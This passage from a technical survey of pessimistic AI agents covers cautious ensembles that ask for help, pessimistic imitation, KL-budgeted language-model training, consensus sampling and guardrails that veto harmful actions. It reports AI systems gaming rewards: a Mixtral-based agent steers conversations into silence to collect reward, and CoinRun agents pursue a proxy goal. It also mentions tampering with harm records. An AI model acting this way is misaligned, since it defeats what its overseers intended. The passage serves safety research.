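### A cheaper Gaussian process

Visit counts measure an agent's ignorance well only if states repeat. When every state is new, the agent has to judge how relevant its past experience is to the current state. A Gaussian process, the curve-fitting method in Cohen's thesis, does this with a kernel, a function that specifies how strongly the values at two points are correlated.

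Suppose the agent models value with a Gaussian process that has a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1 everywhere, then observes a value of 1 at one point, with a noise variance of 0.01. The 5% quantile at that point rises to 0.83. It rises to only 0.16 at a point whose correlation with the first is 0.9, and stays at about −1.6 at an unrelated point. The Gaussian process is therefore automatically pessimistic about unfamiliar inputs, as long as its kernel correctly describes which inputs are alike.

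The obstacle is that the standard calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of data points, $n$, or about a trillion operations for 10,000 points. *Log-Linear-Time Gaussian Processes Using Binary Tree Kernels* (Cohen, Daulton and Osborne, 2022) describes the faster method from the thesis, which puts every data point on a leaf of a binary tree. The correlation between two points depends only on how far down the tree their branches separate. The table of correlations therefore has a simple structure, so a program can store it in space proportional to $n$ and approximately invert it in time proportional to $n$. With sorting, the total time is proportional to $n\log n$, or about 133,000 operations for 10,000 points, ignoring constant factors.

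The comparison on standard regression problems included the Matérn kernel, a common choice that needs the slow calculation, and sparse methods, which summarise the data by a smaller set of points. The binary tree kernel gave the test data the highest likelihood on more datasets than any other method. Its squared error was usually lower than that of the sparse methods, and it often tied with or beat the Matérn kernel. Likelihood is the more relevant score for a pessimistic agent because it penalises error bars that are too narrow as well as poor predictions.

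A tree can treat points that are close together as dissimilar. If it repeatedly splits the interval from 0 to 1 in half, the first split separates 0.49 from 0.51, so the kernel treats 0.51 as more similar to 0.74 than to 0.49. An agent that relied on this tree could be confident about one situation and ignorant about an almost identical one.

Good scores on regression problems have also not been enough to produce a working agent. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes trying to use Gaussian processes as a pessimistic agent's model of the world. He struggled to make them run efficiently while still modelling the value of the agent's state well, and says "something's not working".

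### Two thousand opinions about a shoe

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simple task. The agent sees an image of a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset and has eleven actions. Ten of them name a digit and give a reward of 1 if the digit is right and 0 otherwise. The eleventh, which the paper calls asking for help, always gives 0.25. After training ends and rewards stop, the agent sees something new, such as a picture of a shoe, and should ask for help if it is cautious.

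They trained 2,000 neural networks to predict the reward of each action. Each network started from different random parameters and processed the 60,000 training images in a different order. The networks therefore make similar predictions for digits but may extrapolate differently to shoes. Each serves as a rough sample from a posterior over reward functions, with no need to write down a prior or apply Bayes' rule.

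The agent's policy comes from an algorithm called k-of-N counterfactual regret minimisation. It starts with a random policy and repeats four steps:

1. Draw $N$ networks and calculate what the current policy would earn according to each.
2. Take the $k$ networks with the lowest results and average their reward functions.
3. For each action, calculate how much more it would earn than the policy under that average, and add this to a running total, the action's regret.
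4. Choose actions from now on with probabilities proportional to their positive regrets.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues ran 100 rounds, which uses each of the 2,000 networks once when $N=20$. If $k=N$, the agent plans for the average network. A 1-of-20 agent plans for roughly the worst 5% of its beliefs.

This avoids some of the problems of quantiles. The algorithm ranks complete reward functions by the value each assigns to the whole policy, so the worst case doesn't combine one network's prediction for one state with another network's prediction for the next. It also gives weight to unlikely disasters. If 4% of the networks predict a trap, a 5% quantile excludes them, but 56% of random samples of 20 networks include at least one. A prediction that only one network in 2,000 makes has little influence, since 1% of samples include that network.

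An agent that plans for disagreement among its networks doesn't always ask for help. Suppose 60% of the networks classify a shoe as a 3 and 40% classify it as an 8, all with full confidence. Always answering 3 earns nothing in the worst case, under the networks that predict 8. But choosing between 3 and 8 by tossing a coin earns 0.5 on average under every network, more than the 0.25 for asking for help. If the networks were split evenly among five digits, guessing would earn 0.2 and the agent would ask. In this simplified case, asking is better only when more than four digits are equally plausible. Real networks predict intermediate rewards for strange images, which can make asking better even with fewer plausible digits.

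### How often the agent asked

Mohammedalamen and colleagues tested the agent on images of clothing and of letters. They calculated some policies by ranking the networks by their results over the whole test set, and others by treating each image as a separate problem. The table shows how often the 1-of-20 agent asked for help.

| Images | Whole test set together | Each image separately |
|---|---|---|
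| Digits (familiar) | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| Clothing | 29% | 89% |
| Letters | at most 6% | 68% |

A baseline that acts on one network's predictions asked for help on about 2% of the clothing images and 1% of the letters. The columns differ so much because a network that is pessimistic about the whole test set may be no more pessimistic than other networks about a particular image of a shoe. The right-hand column applies to an agent that faces one important decision.

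Caution also led to unnecessary requests for help on familiar digits. When the algorithm treated each image separately, the agent that planned for the average network got 0.6% of them wrong, and the 1-of-20 agent got 0.3% wrong. The 1-of-20 agent did this by asking for help on 2.8% of the digits, but about nine in ten of these requests replaced answers that were already correct.

How often the agents ask for help also depends on the reward for asking. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues reduced it to 0.1, the agents asked less often about new images, and when the reward was raised to 0.5, cautious agents asked almost every time. The method needs no list of dangerous situations, but the designer must still set this reward, just as the designer of a pessimistic agent must choose $\beta$.

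### Caution without a help button

The next task removes the help action, so the agent has to work out which actions are cautious. Correctly naming digit $a$ now gives a reward of $a+1$, and wrongly naming it gives $-(a+2)/9$. Naming 9 wins 10 or loses 1.22, while naming 0 wins 1 or loses 0.22. A blind guess averages −0.1 whichever digit the agent names. Agents that planned for worse cases chose lower digits when shown clothing and, to a lesser extent, letters. A detector for unfamiliar images would not solve this task on its own, since no single action is marked as safe.

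In a third task, agents can again ask for help, but a signal in the input shows whether it is available. Asking earns a reward of 1/20 when help is available and −11/9 when it isn't. On new images, the cautious agents often asked for help when it was available. When it wasn't, they never asked and chose low digits instead.

Pessimism reduced performance on familiar digits much more than in the first task. The agent that planned for the average network answered about 99.3% correctly. When the algorithm treated each image separately, the 1-of-20 agent answered 84.1% correctly with help available and asked for help on another 10.4%. Without help, it answered 88.5% correctly. The reward system encourages these errors because it penalizes a wrong low digit only slightly, and less than a wrong high digit.

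The last task requires planning. A car drives along a two-lane road and gets a reward of 1 for each space it moves forward. It loses 2 for each space off the road, and twice its speed for hitting an obstacle. It can see only two spaces ahead but can drive at three spaces per step, which is farther than it can see. Obstacles appear only beside the road during training, but on the road in the test.

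Agents that planned for the average network almost always drove at full speed, as they had in training. The more cautious agents drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles, and hit them at lower speeds. Mohammedalamen and colleagues explain that some of the networks had applied the penalty for hitting obstacles beside the road to obstacles on the road as well. The cautious agents gave these pessimistic networks more weight than the others.

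They also proved that, in tasks that never end, the best policy the algorithm finds approaches the most robust one with high probability as the number of rounds grows. The proof takes the distribution of the networks' predictions as given, so it does not show that these predictions include the truth. It also assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the state and is uncertain only about rewards. Mohammedalamen and colleagues expect that, without this assumption, the agent would need policies that depend on its entire history, as those of Cohen and Hutter's agent do.

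The experiments also leave out the mentor. When the agent asks for help, it receives a fixed reward, but nobody takes over and it learns nothing from asking. The tests therefore show whether the agent recognises unfamiliar situations, but not whether it would learn from a mentor and gradually ask less.

The ensemble needed a lot of computation for such small problems. Each experiment with images took about 50 hours on a GPU, and training the networks for the driving task took 833 hours on a CPU. The current version of the algorithm also stores a policy for every state and evaluates it exactly, which would be impossible in a large environment.

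### Do the networks disagree where they should?

Results like those for the clothing images support using ensembles. The networks were trained only on digits, with no examples of unfamiliar images, yet they disagreed enough to make a cautious agent ask for help 89% of the time. An ensemble also needs no special kind of network, so a designer can build one from whatever model already predicts rewards well.

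The letters are a harder test because many look like digits. When the algorithm treated each letter separately, the 1-of-20 agent usually asked for help, but it answered "0" for nearly every letter O. The networks all agreed, although none had been trained on letters. Their agreement was arguably correct, since an O and a zero can be the same shape, but it would have given no warning to an agent in a world where the two had different consequences. The ensemble measures whether its members extrapolate differently, which they are unlikely to do when a new situation resembles an old one.

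Agreement matters for the help action too. The first version of the paper, *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021), explains that all the networks agree on the reward for help in every state, while their disagreement about the other actions pushes the agent towards help. But their shared prediction that help is worth 0.25 when the image is a shoe is also an extrapolation. It is correct because the designers gave help that reward for shoes too. If the help button stopped working whenever shoes appeared, the networks would still agree on 0.25 and the agent would be just as likely to press it.

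The agent stopped being cautious when it had very little training data. Mohammedalamen and colleagues repeated the first task with noise added to the rewards and trained the networks on 1%, 10% or 100% of the images. At 10%, the link between planning for worse cases and asking for help was even stronger than with the full set. At 1%, or 600 images, planning for worse cases no longer made the agent ask more. The networks had not yet learned that help always gives a small reward, so their estimates were as uncertain for help as for everything else. Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids this problem because asking is built into its design, so it doesn't have to learn the reward for asking first.

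A more serious worry is that all the networks may learn the same wrong lesson. Another team at AI Safety Camp trained agents on CoinRun, a video game where the goal is to collect a coin, usually at the end of the level. When the team moved the coin, the agents ignored it and ran to the end. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Danesh and colleagues (2024) describe this kind of failure as learning a proxy goal that matches the true one only during training. They explore whether an agent could avoid the damage by asking a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations.

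An ensemble would help here only if some of its networks had learned to value the coin and others the end of the level. If the coin is always at the end during training, both goals fit the data perfectly, and random starting parameters may not be enough to produce networks of both kinds. If the end of the level is much easier to learn, 2,000 networks could all learn to value it. The ensemble worked in the driving task because some of its networks happened to learn that obstacles are bad everywhere.

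Randomised priors are one way to make disagreement between networks less dependent on luck. *PEBL* (Smit, Ponnambalam and colleagues, 2021) uses them in pessimistic ensembles for agents that learn from a fixed set of data. Each network's output includes a random function that never changes. Training corrects for this function where there are data, but the random differences remain elsewhere, so the networks disagree about inputs far from the data. This is less likely to help with CoinRun, where the moved coin looks familiar and the networks would need to disagree about what the reward was for.

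*Safety cases for Pessimism* describes a more direct approach, similar to the adversary that Cohen suggested for the pessimistic agent. Instead of training several networks that might not disagree, an adversary trains a single pessimistic world-model, which must fit past observations and rewards almost as well as the best model does. In CoinRun, the adversary could search specifically for the explanation under which running to the end earns nothing. The size of the allowed gap in fit is important, because too large a gap lets the adversary make almost every plan look terrible, and too small a gap prevents it from departing from the best model's predictions.

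Benjamin Plaut, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, notes in a research agenda that recognising unfamiliar inputs is well studied in image classification but less so for agents, where the safety risks are greatest. An agent that uses an ensemble to choose plans looks for plans that score well, so it tends to find those for which even the ensemble's lowest estimate is too high. An image classifier doesn't have this problem, because its mistakes don't influence which images it sees next. The size of an ensemble also limits what a safety bound could guarantee, since even 2,000 networks can't represent a possibility with a posterior probability far below 1/2,000.

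## Pessimistic imitation and a language-model experiment

The agents described so far all pursue reward. An imitator only tries to act as its mentor would, so it needs a model of the mentor but no model of the world. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) define a pessimistic imitator and run it on a toy problem with about half a million models. A later paper proposes using a pessimistic imitator to restrain language models, but its experiment uses an ordinary one.

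### How the imitator acts

Cohen and colleagues call the mentor the demonstrator. Like the pessimistic agent, the imitator keeps a posterior over the policies that the demonstrator might be following, and learns about them only on steps where the demonstrator acts. At every step it ranks the policies by posterior weight and keeps the $n$-th policy, $\pi_n$, if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the running total:

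$$w(\pi_n\mid h_{<t})\;\ge\;\alpha\sum_{m\le n}w(\pi_m\mid h_{<t})$$

The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any kept policy gives it. These probabilities add up to less than one whenever the kept policies disagree. The remainder, $\theta_t$, is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

Suppose three policies have posteriors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and give the two available actions probabilities of (0.9, 0.1), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8). With $\alpha=0.2$, the imitator keeps the second policy because 0.3 is more than $0.2\times0.9=0.18$, and drops the third because 0.1 is less than $0.2\times1$. It then takes the first action with probability 0.6, takes the second with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.3. With $\alpha=0.05$ it would keep the third policy too, and the probability of asking would rise to 0.7. An ordinary Bayesian imitator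 would average the three predictions, weighted by their posteriors, so it would take the first action with probability 0.74 and never ask.

The $n$-th policy can hold at most $1/n$ of the running total, so the imitator never keeps more than $1/\alpha$ policies. If $\alpha$ is too high, the imitator can easily leave out the demonstrator's true policy. For example, with 1,000 equally likely policies and $\alpha=0.01$, it keeps only 100, which probably don't include the true one.

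### The guarantees

All the guarantees assume that the demonstrator's true policy, $\pi^d$, is in the class and has a prior weight $w(\pi^d)$. Since the running total never exceeds one, the true policy can drop out only if its posterior weight falls below $\alpha$. As in the safety proof for the reward-seeking pessimistic agent, the weight of the truth has a probability of at most $1/c$ of ever falling to $1/c$ of its starting value. It follows that

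$$P\big(\pi^d\text{ is always kept}\big)\;\ge\;1-\frac{\alpha}{w(\pi^d)}$$

If $\alpha$ is below $\delta\,w(\pi^d)$, the imitator therefore keeps the true policy forever with probability at least $1-\delta$.

A second theorem limits how often the imitator asks. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ available actions,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^{\,3}\Big]\;\le\;|\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w(\pi^d)}+12\Big)$$

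The cube appears because the imitator learns only from steps where the demonstrator acts. Cohen and colleagues show that when a learner sees every step, the squared disagreement among its leading models has a finite expected sum. The imitator sees the demonstrator act with probability $\theta_t$, which also measures the disagreement, so the proof bounds the expected sum of $\theta_t\times\theta_t^2=\theta_t^3$. The number of requests can still grow without limit even when this sum is finite. If $\theta_t$ were $1/\sqrt t$, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps.

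As long as the true policy is among those kept, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to take a given action on its own. If we include the chance that it asks the demonstrator, the total probability of any action is at most $1+\theta_t$ times the demonstrator's, so an action the demonstrator would never take is still impossible. To bound the probability of a rare event, we multiply these factors across steps. If the probabilities of asking add up to 5 over some history, that history is at most $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely as with the demonstrator in control.

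Cohen and colleagues turn this into a limit on the probability of any bad event, but the limit is extremely loose. Suppose there are two actions, the true policy has a prior weight of one half, $\alpha$ is 0.01, and the imitator runs for 100 steps. For the theorem to guarantee at most a 1% probability that the imitator both keeps the true policy and causes the event, the demonstrator's probability of causing it must be below about $10^{-21{,}000}$. The theorem also requires the environment and the demonstrator to respond to an action in the same way whoever took it. A client who stopped trusting recommendations after learning that a program wrote them would violate this condition.

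The theorems give finite bounds for an agent in a general environment that never restarts, which Cohen and colleagues say are the first of their kind. They also list several weaknesses. Since $\alpha$ must be below $w(\pi^d)$, the limit on asking grows at least as fast as the fourth power of $1/w(\pi^d)$, and they don't know whether a better rate is possible. Choosing $\alpha$ requires an estimate of $w(\pi^d)$, and they have no general advice on how to make one.

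A demonstrator-only period at the start, like the one Cohen and Hutter suggest for their agent, can raise $w(\pi^d)$. This works well if many of the wrong policies soon make wrong predictions, but badly if each differs from the true policy at only one step, because the demonstrator then refutes them one at a time.

### A travel agency with half a million models

In the toy problem, the demonstrator works for a travel agency with three clients. When a client needs a restaurant, she decides yes or no on each of four features, such as whether it has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, she says yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The twelve unknown probabilities allow $3^{12}=531{,}441$ possible policies. A client leaves if the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under the client's own. A client who always wants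 a Michelin star therefore leaves the first time the demonstrator recommends a restaurant without one.

Cohen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to $10^{-14}$ and ran the imitator for 32,768 steps with 20 random seeds. It asked the demonstrator 487 times on average, with a spread of about 53, and no client left. A client needs a recommendation on three steps in eight, so the imitator asked for help with about 4% of the recommendations.

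The posterior printed for step 1,000 of one run shows how cautious the imitator is. By then it had seen the demonstrator choose 44 restaurants for the second client, and nearly all the posterior weight was on one policy, but $\alpha$ was so small that the imitator still kept several others. For one combination of features, the kept policies gave probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, and the imitator used 0.11. If we take the lowest probability for each combination, the imitator would have asked the demonstrator about 63% of the time when this client needed a restaurant.

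The same posterior explains the number of requests. On average, three demonstrations give one bit of evidence about whether a probability is 1/3 or 2/3, and the imitator drops a wrong policy only when the evidence against it reaches about 46.5 bits. This takes around 140 demonstrations per client, or 420 for all three. In practice it takes somewhat more, because the imitator keeps asking until it has settled the slowest feature.

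The theorem on requests doesn't help predict this number. With a uniform prior, it bounds the sum of cubed probabilities by about $2\times10^{50}$, but a sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768. In this problem, the number of requests depends on the logarithm of $1/\alpha$. Raising $\alpha$ to $10^{-7}$ would roughly halve the number of requests, and the true policy would still have about a 95% chance of not dropping out.

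An averaging imitator would probably have lost clients, though Cohen and colleagues didn't run one for comparison. If it had started with equal weights and seen five restaurants chosen for someone who always wants a Michelin star, all of them with one, it would still choose a restaurant without one about 4% of the time. The pessimistic imitator never does so on its own, because the true policy gives that choice a probability of zero. The toy problem tests the rule under ideal conditions, since the true policy was in the class by construction and the demonstrator's choices for each client did not depend on anything that had happened before.

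### A language model that learned to say nothing

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often penalise the model for moving too far from a base policy, usually the same model before this training. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Mentee uses to compare its beliefs before and after mentoring. For two policies it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_x\pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\beta(x)}$$

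Here $\pi$ is the trained policy and $\beta$ is the base policy, not the threshold of the same name. If an agent always does something that the base policy does with probability $p$, the divergence is $\ln(1/p)$. A total budget of 10 nats therefore lets an agent do something in every conversation that the base policy does in one out of 22,000. With 20 nats, the base policy could do it in as few as one in 485 million.

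Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that this restraint is unreliable when the base policy only imitates people. Suppose the demonstrator never takes a certain action, but an imitator gives it a probability of 0.001 because it can't rule the action out. The imitator is excellent by the usual standard, since the divergence from the demonstrator to the imitator is only 0.001 nats. But an agent that always takes that action is just 6.9 nats away from the imitator, while its divergence from the demonstrator is infinite.

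They prove a stronger result for a Bayesian imitator that uses the universal mixture. Whenever something unprecedented happens, some policy can earn almost the maximum reward from then on while staying close to the imitator. The policy's divergence from the imitator is limited by the number of bits needed to describe the event, the reward function and the target level of reward, plus a constant. The proof gives every program in the mixture a twin that behaves identically until the event and maximises reward afterwards, so the two can't be distinguished from earlier observations. The pessimistic agent's safety proof also uses a twin, $\mu_E$, but there it is a protection because the agent plans for the worst case. The Bayesian imitator averages over programs, which leaves some probability on a dangerous twin. More training data would help only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and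 this happens extremely slowly.

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model from Mistral. The agent plays a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral plays the student. After each student reply, a second model rates from 0 to 1 how positive it sounds, and this rating is the agent's reward. The conversation ends after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

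The base policy is also Mixtral. The agent reads Mixtral's internal activations, and a single trained layer adjusts the probability of each possible next token. Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but the agent either ignored it once it had found a high reward or, with a larger penalty, never learned anything. They then built a fixed budget for the whole conversation into the agent and let it choose when to use it. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

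The agents tended towards empty replies. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and gets a reward of 0.5, and after the teacher has been silent a few times, Mixtral assigns a higher probability to further silence from both sides. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it to start this pattern and little to continue it. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agent to change the spacing or ensure that every reply was empty, but it used almost all of that budget to move in the same direction.

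Silence gives a higher total reward because the rewards add up over replies. If a friendly exchange takes 40 tokens and earns a reward of 1, a conversation has room for six exchanges, and the total is about 6. If a silent exchange takes 8 tokens and earns 0.5, there is room for 32 exchanges, and the total is 16.

Cohen and colleagues then doubled the length of the conversations without raising the total budget, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although a lower divergence per token might suggest behavior closer to the base policy. Once the agent has used part of its budget to start a pattern, a longer conversation gives it more time to benefit. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend that developers watch the total divergence instead of the divergence per token.

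GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, also compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the agent with the larger budget, with 95% confidence intervals. The base model counts as having a budget of zero.

| Comparison | Chosen as better | Chosen as more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% ± 3.6 | 4.0% ± 2.2 |
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% ± 4.1 | 29.0% ± 5.1 |
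| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% ± 4.3 | 14.3% ± 4.0 |

The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that an agent can exploit a simple behaviour to which the imitator assigns a low but nonzero probability. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not verify another part, that policies with very high reward tend to be simple, because silence would be simple whatever the reward was. Mixtral, the imitator, is also not explicitly Bayesian. The agents' actual distance from human behaviour is unknown. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 training conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat agent was more than 10 nats from the human text, but they did not count such conversations.

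### The pessimistic base policy, which nobody ran

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with the pessimistic one. If the true policy is among those kept, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. An agent then never diverges more from the demonstrator than from the pessimistic imitator, so a budget that limits its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the demonstrator.

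In the two-policy example, suppose the first kept policy, which predicts (0.9, 0.1), is the true one. An agent that always takes the second action then diverges from the demonstrator by $\ln10=2.3$ nats per step. The posterior-weighted average of the two kept policies gives this action a probability of 0.2, so the divergence from the average is only 1.6 nats. The lowest probability that either kept policy gives this action is 0.1, and using it gives the correct 2.3 nats.

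The drawback is that the agent must sometimes decline to act. In the same example, the lowest probabilities add up to 0.7, so any policy that always acts is at least $-\ln0.7=0.36$ nats per step away from the pessimistic imitator. If the kept policies disagreed this much at every token, a budget of 20 nats would run out after 56 tokens. The agent therefore needs to be allowed to leave a choice open, preferably with a person available to make it.

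The Mixtral experiment did not test the pessimistic imitator. Cohen and colleagues had no tractable version of it, and they call finding one an open question. They think an ensemble of models might be a step in the right direction, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse one without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant explanations of the demonstrator's behaviour. The guarantee fails if every model in the ensemble assigns some probability to an action the demonstrator would never take, because the lowest of those probabilities is still above zero and a reward-seeking agent can amplify it. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), the version published the following year, still describes the pessimistic alternative as theoretical.

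Even a working version would limit what the agent could achieve. In a forum discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objects that the plan works only until somebody wants an AI to do what people could not. Someone replied that past rewards are also hard to extrapolate to new situations, so imitation may not be the more limited approach. A further response was that rewards extrapolate further than behaviour does, since people might well reward a chess win or a cure for malaria even if they would not have taken some of the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues accept part of the objection. They expect their approach to allow performance somewhat above the human level while avoiding catastrophe, but they offer no route to the best possible performance.

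### Methods that come close

Several runnable methods use parts of the same idea. In robotics, ensembles already help decide when an expert should step in. *CubeDAgger* (2025) describes a robot that favours the expert's action when the members of its ensemble disagree too much, and blends that action with its own instead of switching abruptly between them. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, study an imitator that can stop when its demonstrations no longer apply because the environment responds differently than it did in training.

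For language models, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) proposes training several models on human preferences, treating each as a separate estimate of the true reward, and using the lowest estimate for each response. This method is pessimistic about the reward and still uses an ordinary model as its base policy, whereas the pessimistic imitator is pessimistic about what the demonstrator would do.

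The most similar method is consensus sampling, which *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) introduces for combining several generative models when some may be unsafe. The algorithm picks one of $k$ models at random and draws a response from it. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models give the response, divided by the average of all $k$ probabilities. If it rejects the response, it tries again, and after $R$ failures it gives no answer.

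With $s=1$ and a single attempt, this is exactly the imitator's rule for a fixed set of kept models. For the predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), the averages are 0.75 and 0.25. The algorithm accepts the first response with probability $0.6/0.75=0.8$ and the second with probability $0.1/0.25=0.4$. It gives the first response with probability 0.6, the second with probability 0.1, and no response with probability 0.3. With three attempts, the chance of no response falls to 2.7%.

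The probability of an unsafe output is at most $R$ times the average for the $s$ safest models, and nobody needs to know which models those are. Kalai and colleagues ran the algorithm with $s=2$ on 30 prompts, using three sources of images, one of which hid a number in its pictures. The algorithm never returned a picture with a hidden number. It gave no answer to 37% of the prompts when allowed one attempt, and answered them all when allowed four. They describe the test as a sanity check, and with only 30 prompts the true failure rate could be as high as 12%. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) reports that consensus sampling becomes much less secure if an adversary controls the unsafe models, and proposes identifying such models and excluding them from the decision.

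Consensus sampling has no posterior and does not learn from a demonstrator when it declines to answer, so it can't become more confident with experience. Its main practical obstacle is that, as Kalai and colleagues warn, even harmless language models may overlap very little, and the overlap can shrink exponentially as responses get longer. They expect more overlap when the answer is short and tightly specified, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula. The same obstacle would affect a pessimistic language model. An imitator that asked for help on 5% of tokens would finish a 200-token reply by itself only about once in 28,500 attempts.

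## Two bandit experiments with worst-case evaluation

Nobody has yet found a tractable way to run the pessimistic imitator as a language model, but in a bandit the list of hypotheses can be short enough for a program to find the exact worst case. Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and five co-authors used the worst case in a bandit to block an agent's dangerous actions. Manish Aryal and colleagues built an agent that chooses its actions using the worst case. The first method needs the true hypothesis to be on its list, while the second is meant for worlds too complicated to put on any list.

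### A veto based on a cautious hypothesis

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guardrail, a program that checks each action before the agent takes it and rejects it if the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold $C$. The guardrail keeps a posterior over hypotheses. Each hypothesis $\nu$ predicts the observations and gives a probability $H_\nu(a)$ that action $a$ causes harm. The true hypothesis $\nu^*$ is unknown, so the guardrail looks for one that is still plausible and predicts at least as much harm as $\nu^*$ does.

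The simpler way to find one is to multiply each hypothesis's posterior by the harm it predicts, and take the hypothesis with the largest product:

$$\tilde\nu=\arg\max_{\nu}\;w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\,H_\nu(a)$$

Suppose hypothesis A has a posterior of 0.9 and predicts harm with probability 0.01, while B has a posterior of 0.1 and predicts harm with probability 0.5. Multiplying each posterior by the predicted probability of harm gives 0.009 for A and 0.05 for B, so the guardrail uses B and estimates the risk at 0.5. If B's posterior later falls to 0.01, its product drops to 0.005, and the guardrail switches to A.

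This works once the true hypothesis has the highest posterior, because another hypothesis can then have a larger product only if it predicts more harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that this eventually happens if the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and no two hypotheses are identical. They do not bound how long this takes. An agent that changes its behaviour as it learns also changes what it observes, which breaks the first condition.

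For that case they apply the pessimistic imitator's rule, with its cutoff $\alpha$, to hypotheses about the world. The guardrail takes the highest probability of harm that any kept hypothesis predicts. If $\alpha<\delta\,w(\nu^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the following holds at every step and for every action:

$$H_{\nu^*}(a)\;\le\;\max_{\nu\ \text{kept}}H_\nu(a)$$

The proof is the same as the imitator's and relies on the truth probably never losing enough weight to drop out of the kept set. Bengio and colleagues also give a bound that needs no kept set. This bound is the largest product of posterior and harm, divided by $\delta\,w(\nu^*)$. With a prior of 1/1,024 on the truth and $\delta=0.05$, it is 20,480 times that product, so it is often above 1 and therefore uninformative.

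The kept set also offers some protection against tampering. Suppose one hypothesis predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when somebody records harm. As long as the records are accurate, the two make identical predictions, so no evidence can distinguish them. With a small enough $\alpha$, the guardrail probably keeps both. If the first hypothesis counts interfering with the records as harm, the guardrail can reject the first attempt.

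### The exploding bandit

The test uses a bandit with ten arms. Each arm has a random subset of ten possible features, and the agent can see which ones. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that are on a hidden list. Individual rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. The guardrail starts by giving equal weight to all $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible lists, and the program draws the true list from the same 1,024.

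The bandit explodes if a single reward exceeds a threshold $E$, so the best arms are also the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues set $E$ to the best arm's expected average reward, which is about 4. Pulling an arm with an average reward of 4 therefore causes an explosion about half the time, compared with roughly 15% for an average of 3 and about 2% for an average of 2. The agent favours arms with higher expected rewards but chooses partly at random. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the bandit explodes or the guardrail rejects every arm.

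They compared the two cautious rules with a guardrail that averages the predicted harm over the posterior and an idealized one that uses the true probability. The table shows results from 10,000 episodes per setting, with each explosion counted as a death.

| Guardrail | Small $C$ | $C$ up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | almost no deaths | many deaths at 0.1 |
| Posterior average | no deaths | frequent deaths, and usually less reward than with the true probability |
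| Kept set, $\alpha$ near 0 | few deaths, little reward | few deaths, little reward |
| Kept set, middling $\alpha$ | close to the posterior average | close to the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Kept set, $\alpha$ near 1 | frequent deaths | more reward at first, then less at 0.1 because of early deaths |
| Largest product | few deaths, little reward | few deaths, little reward |

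Even perfect knowledge did not prevent deaths at $C=0.1$, because the threshold applies to one step at a time. Bengio and colleagues note that 25 actions with a 10% risk each would be fatal in 93% of episodes. In this bandit, the cheating guardrail allows arms with an average of 2 but not 3, and pulling an arm with an average of 2 25 times would cause an explosion about 40% of the time.

Some results depended on the explosion threshold $E$. In the first version of the paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), $E$ was the average reward of the best arm in that episode, so pulling that arm always carried a 50% risk. The agent earned little under the guardrail with $\alpha$ near 1 because it died too soon. The later version used a fixed threshold, and the same loose guardrail brought extra reward over part of the range.

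### Too strict at one end, too loose at the other

The strict guardrail often rejects every arm before the first pull. The theorem gives a guarantee only if $\alpha$ is below 1/1,024, and at that level the guardrail starts by keeping every hypothesis, including one that puts all ten features on the list. Under that hypothesis, an arm's average reward equals its number of features, which is typically five. At $C=0.1$, the guardrail can therefore accept only arms with at most two features. In 57% of episodes there is no such arm, so the episode ends at once with no reward. A guardrail that averages over the posterior accepts arms with up to four features, and 99% of episodes have at least one.

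The largest-product rule starts out equally strict, since with equal weights the largest product belongs to whichever hypothesis predicts the most harm.

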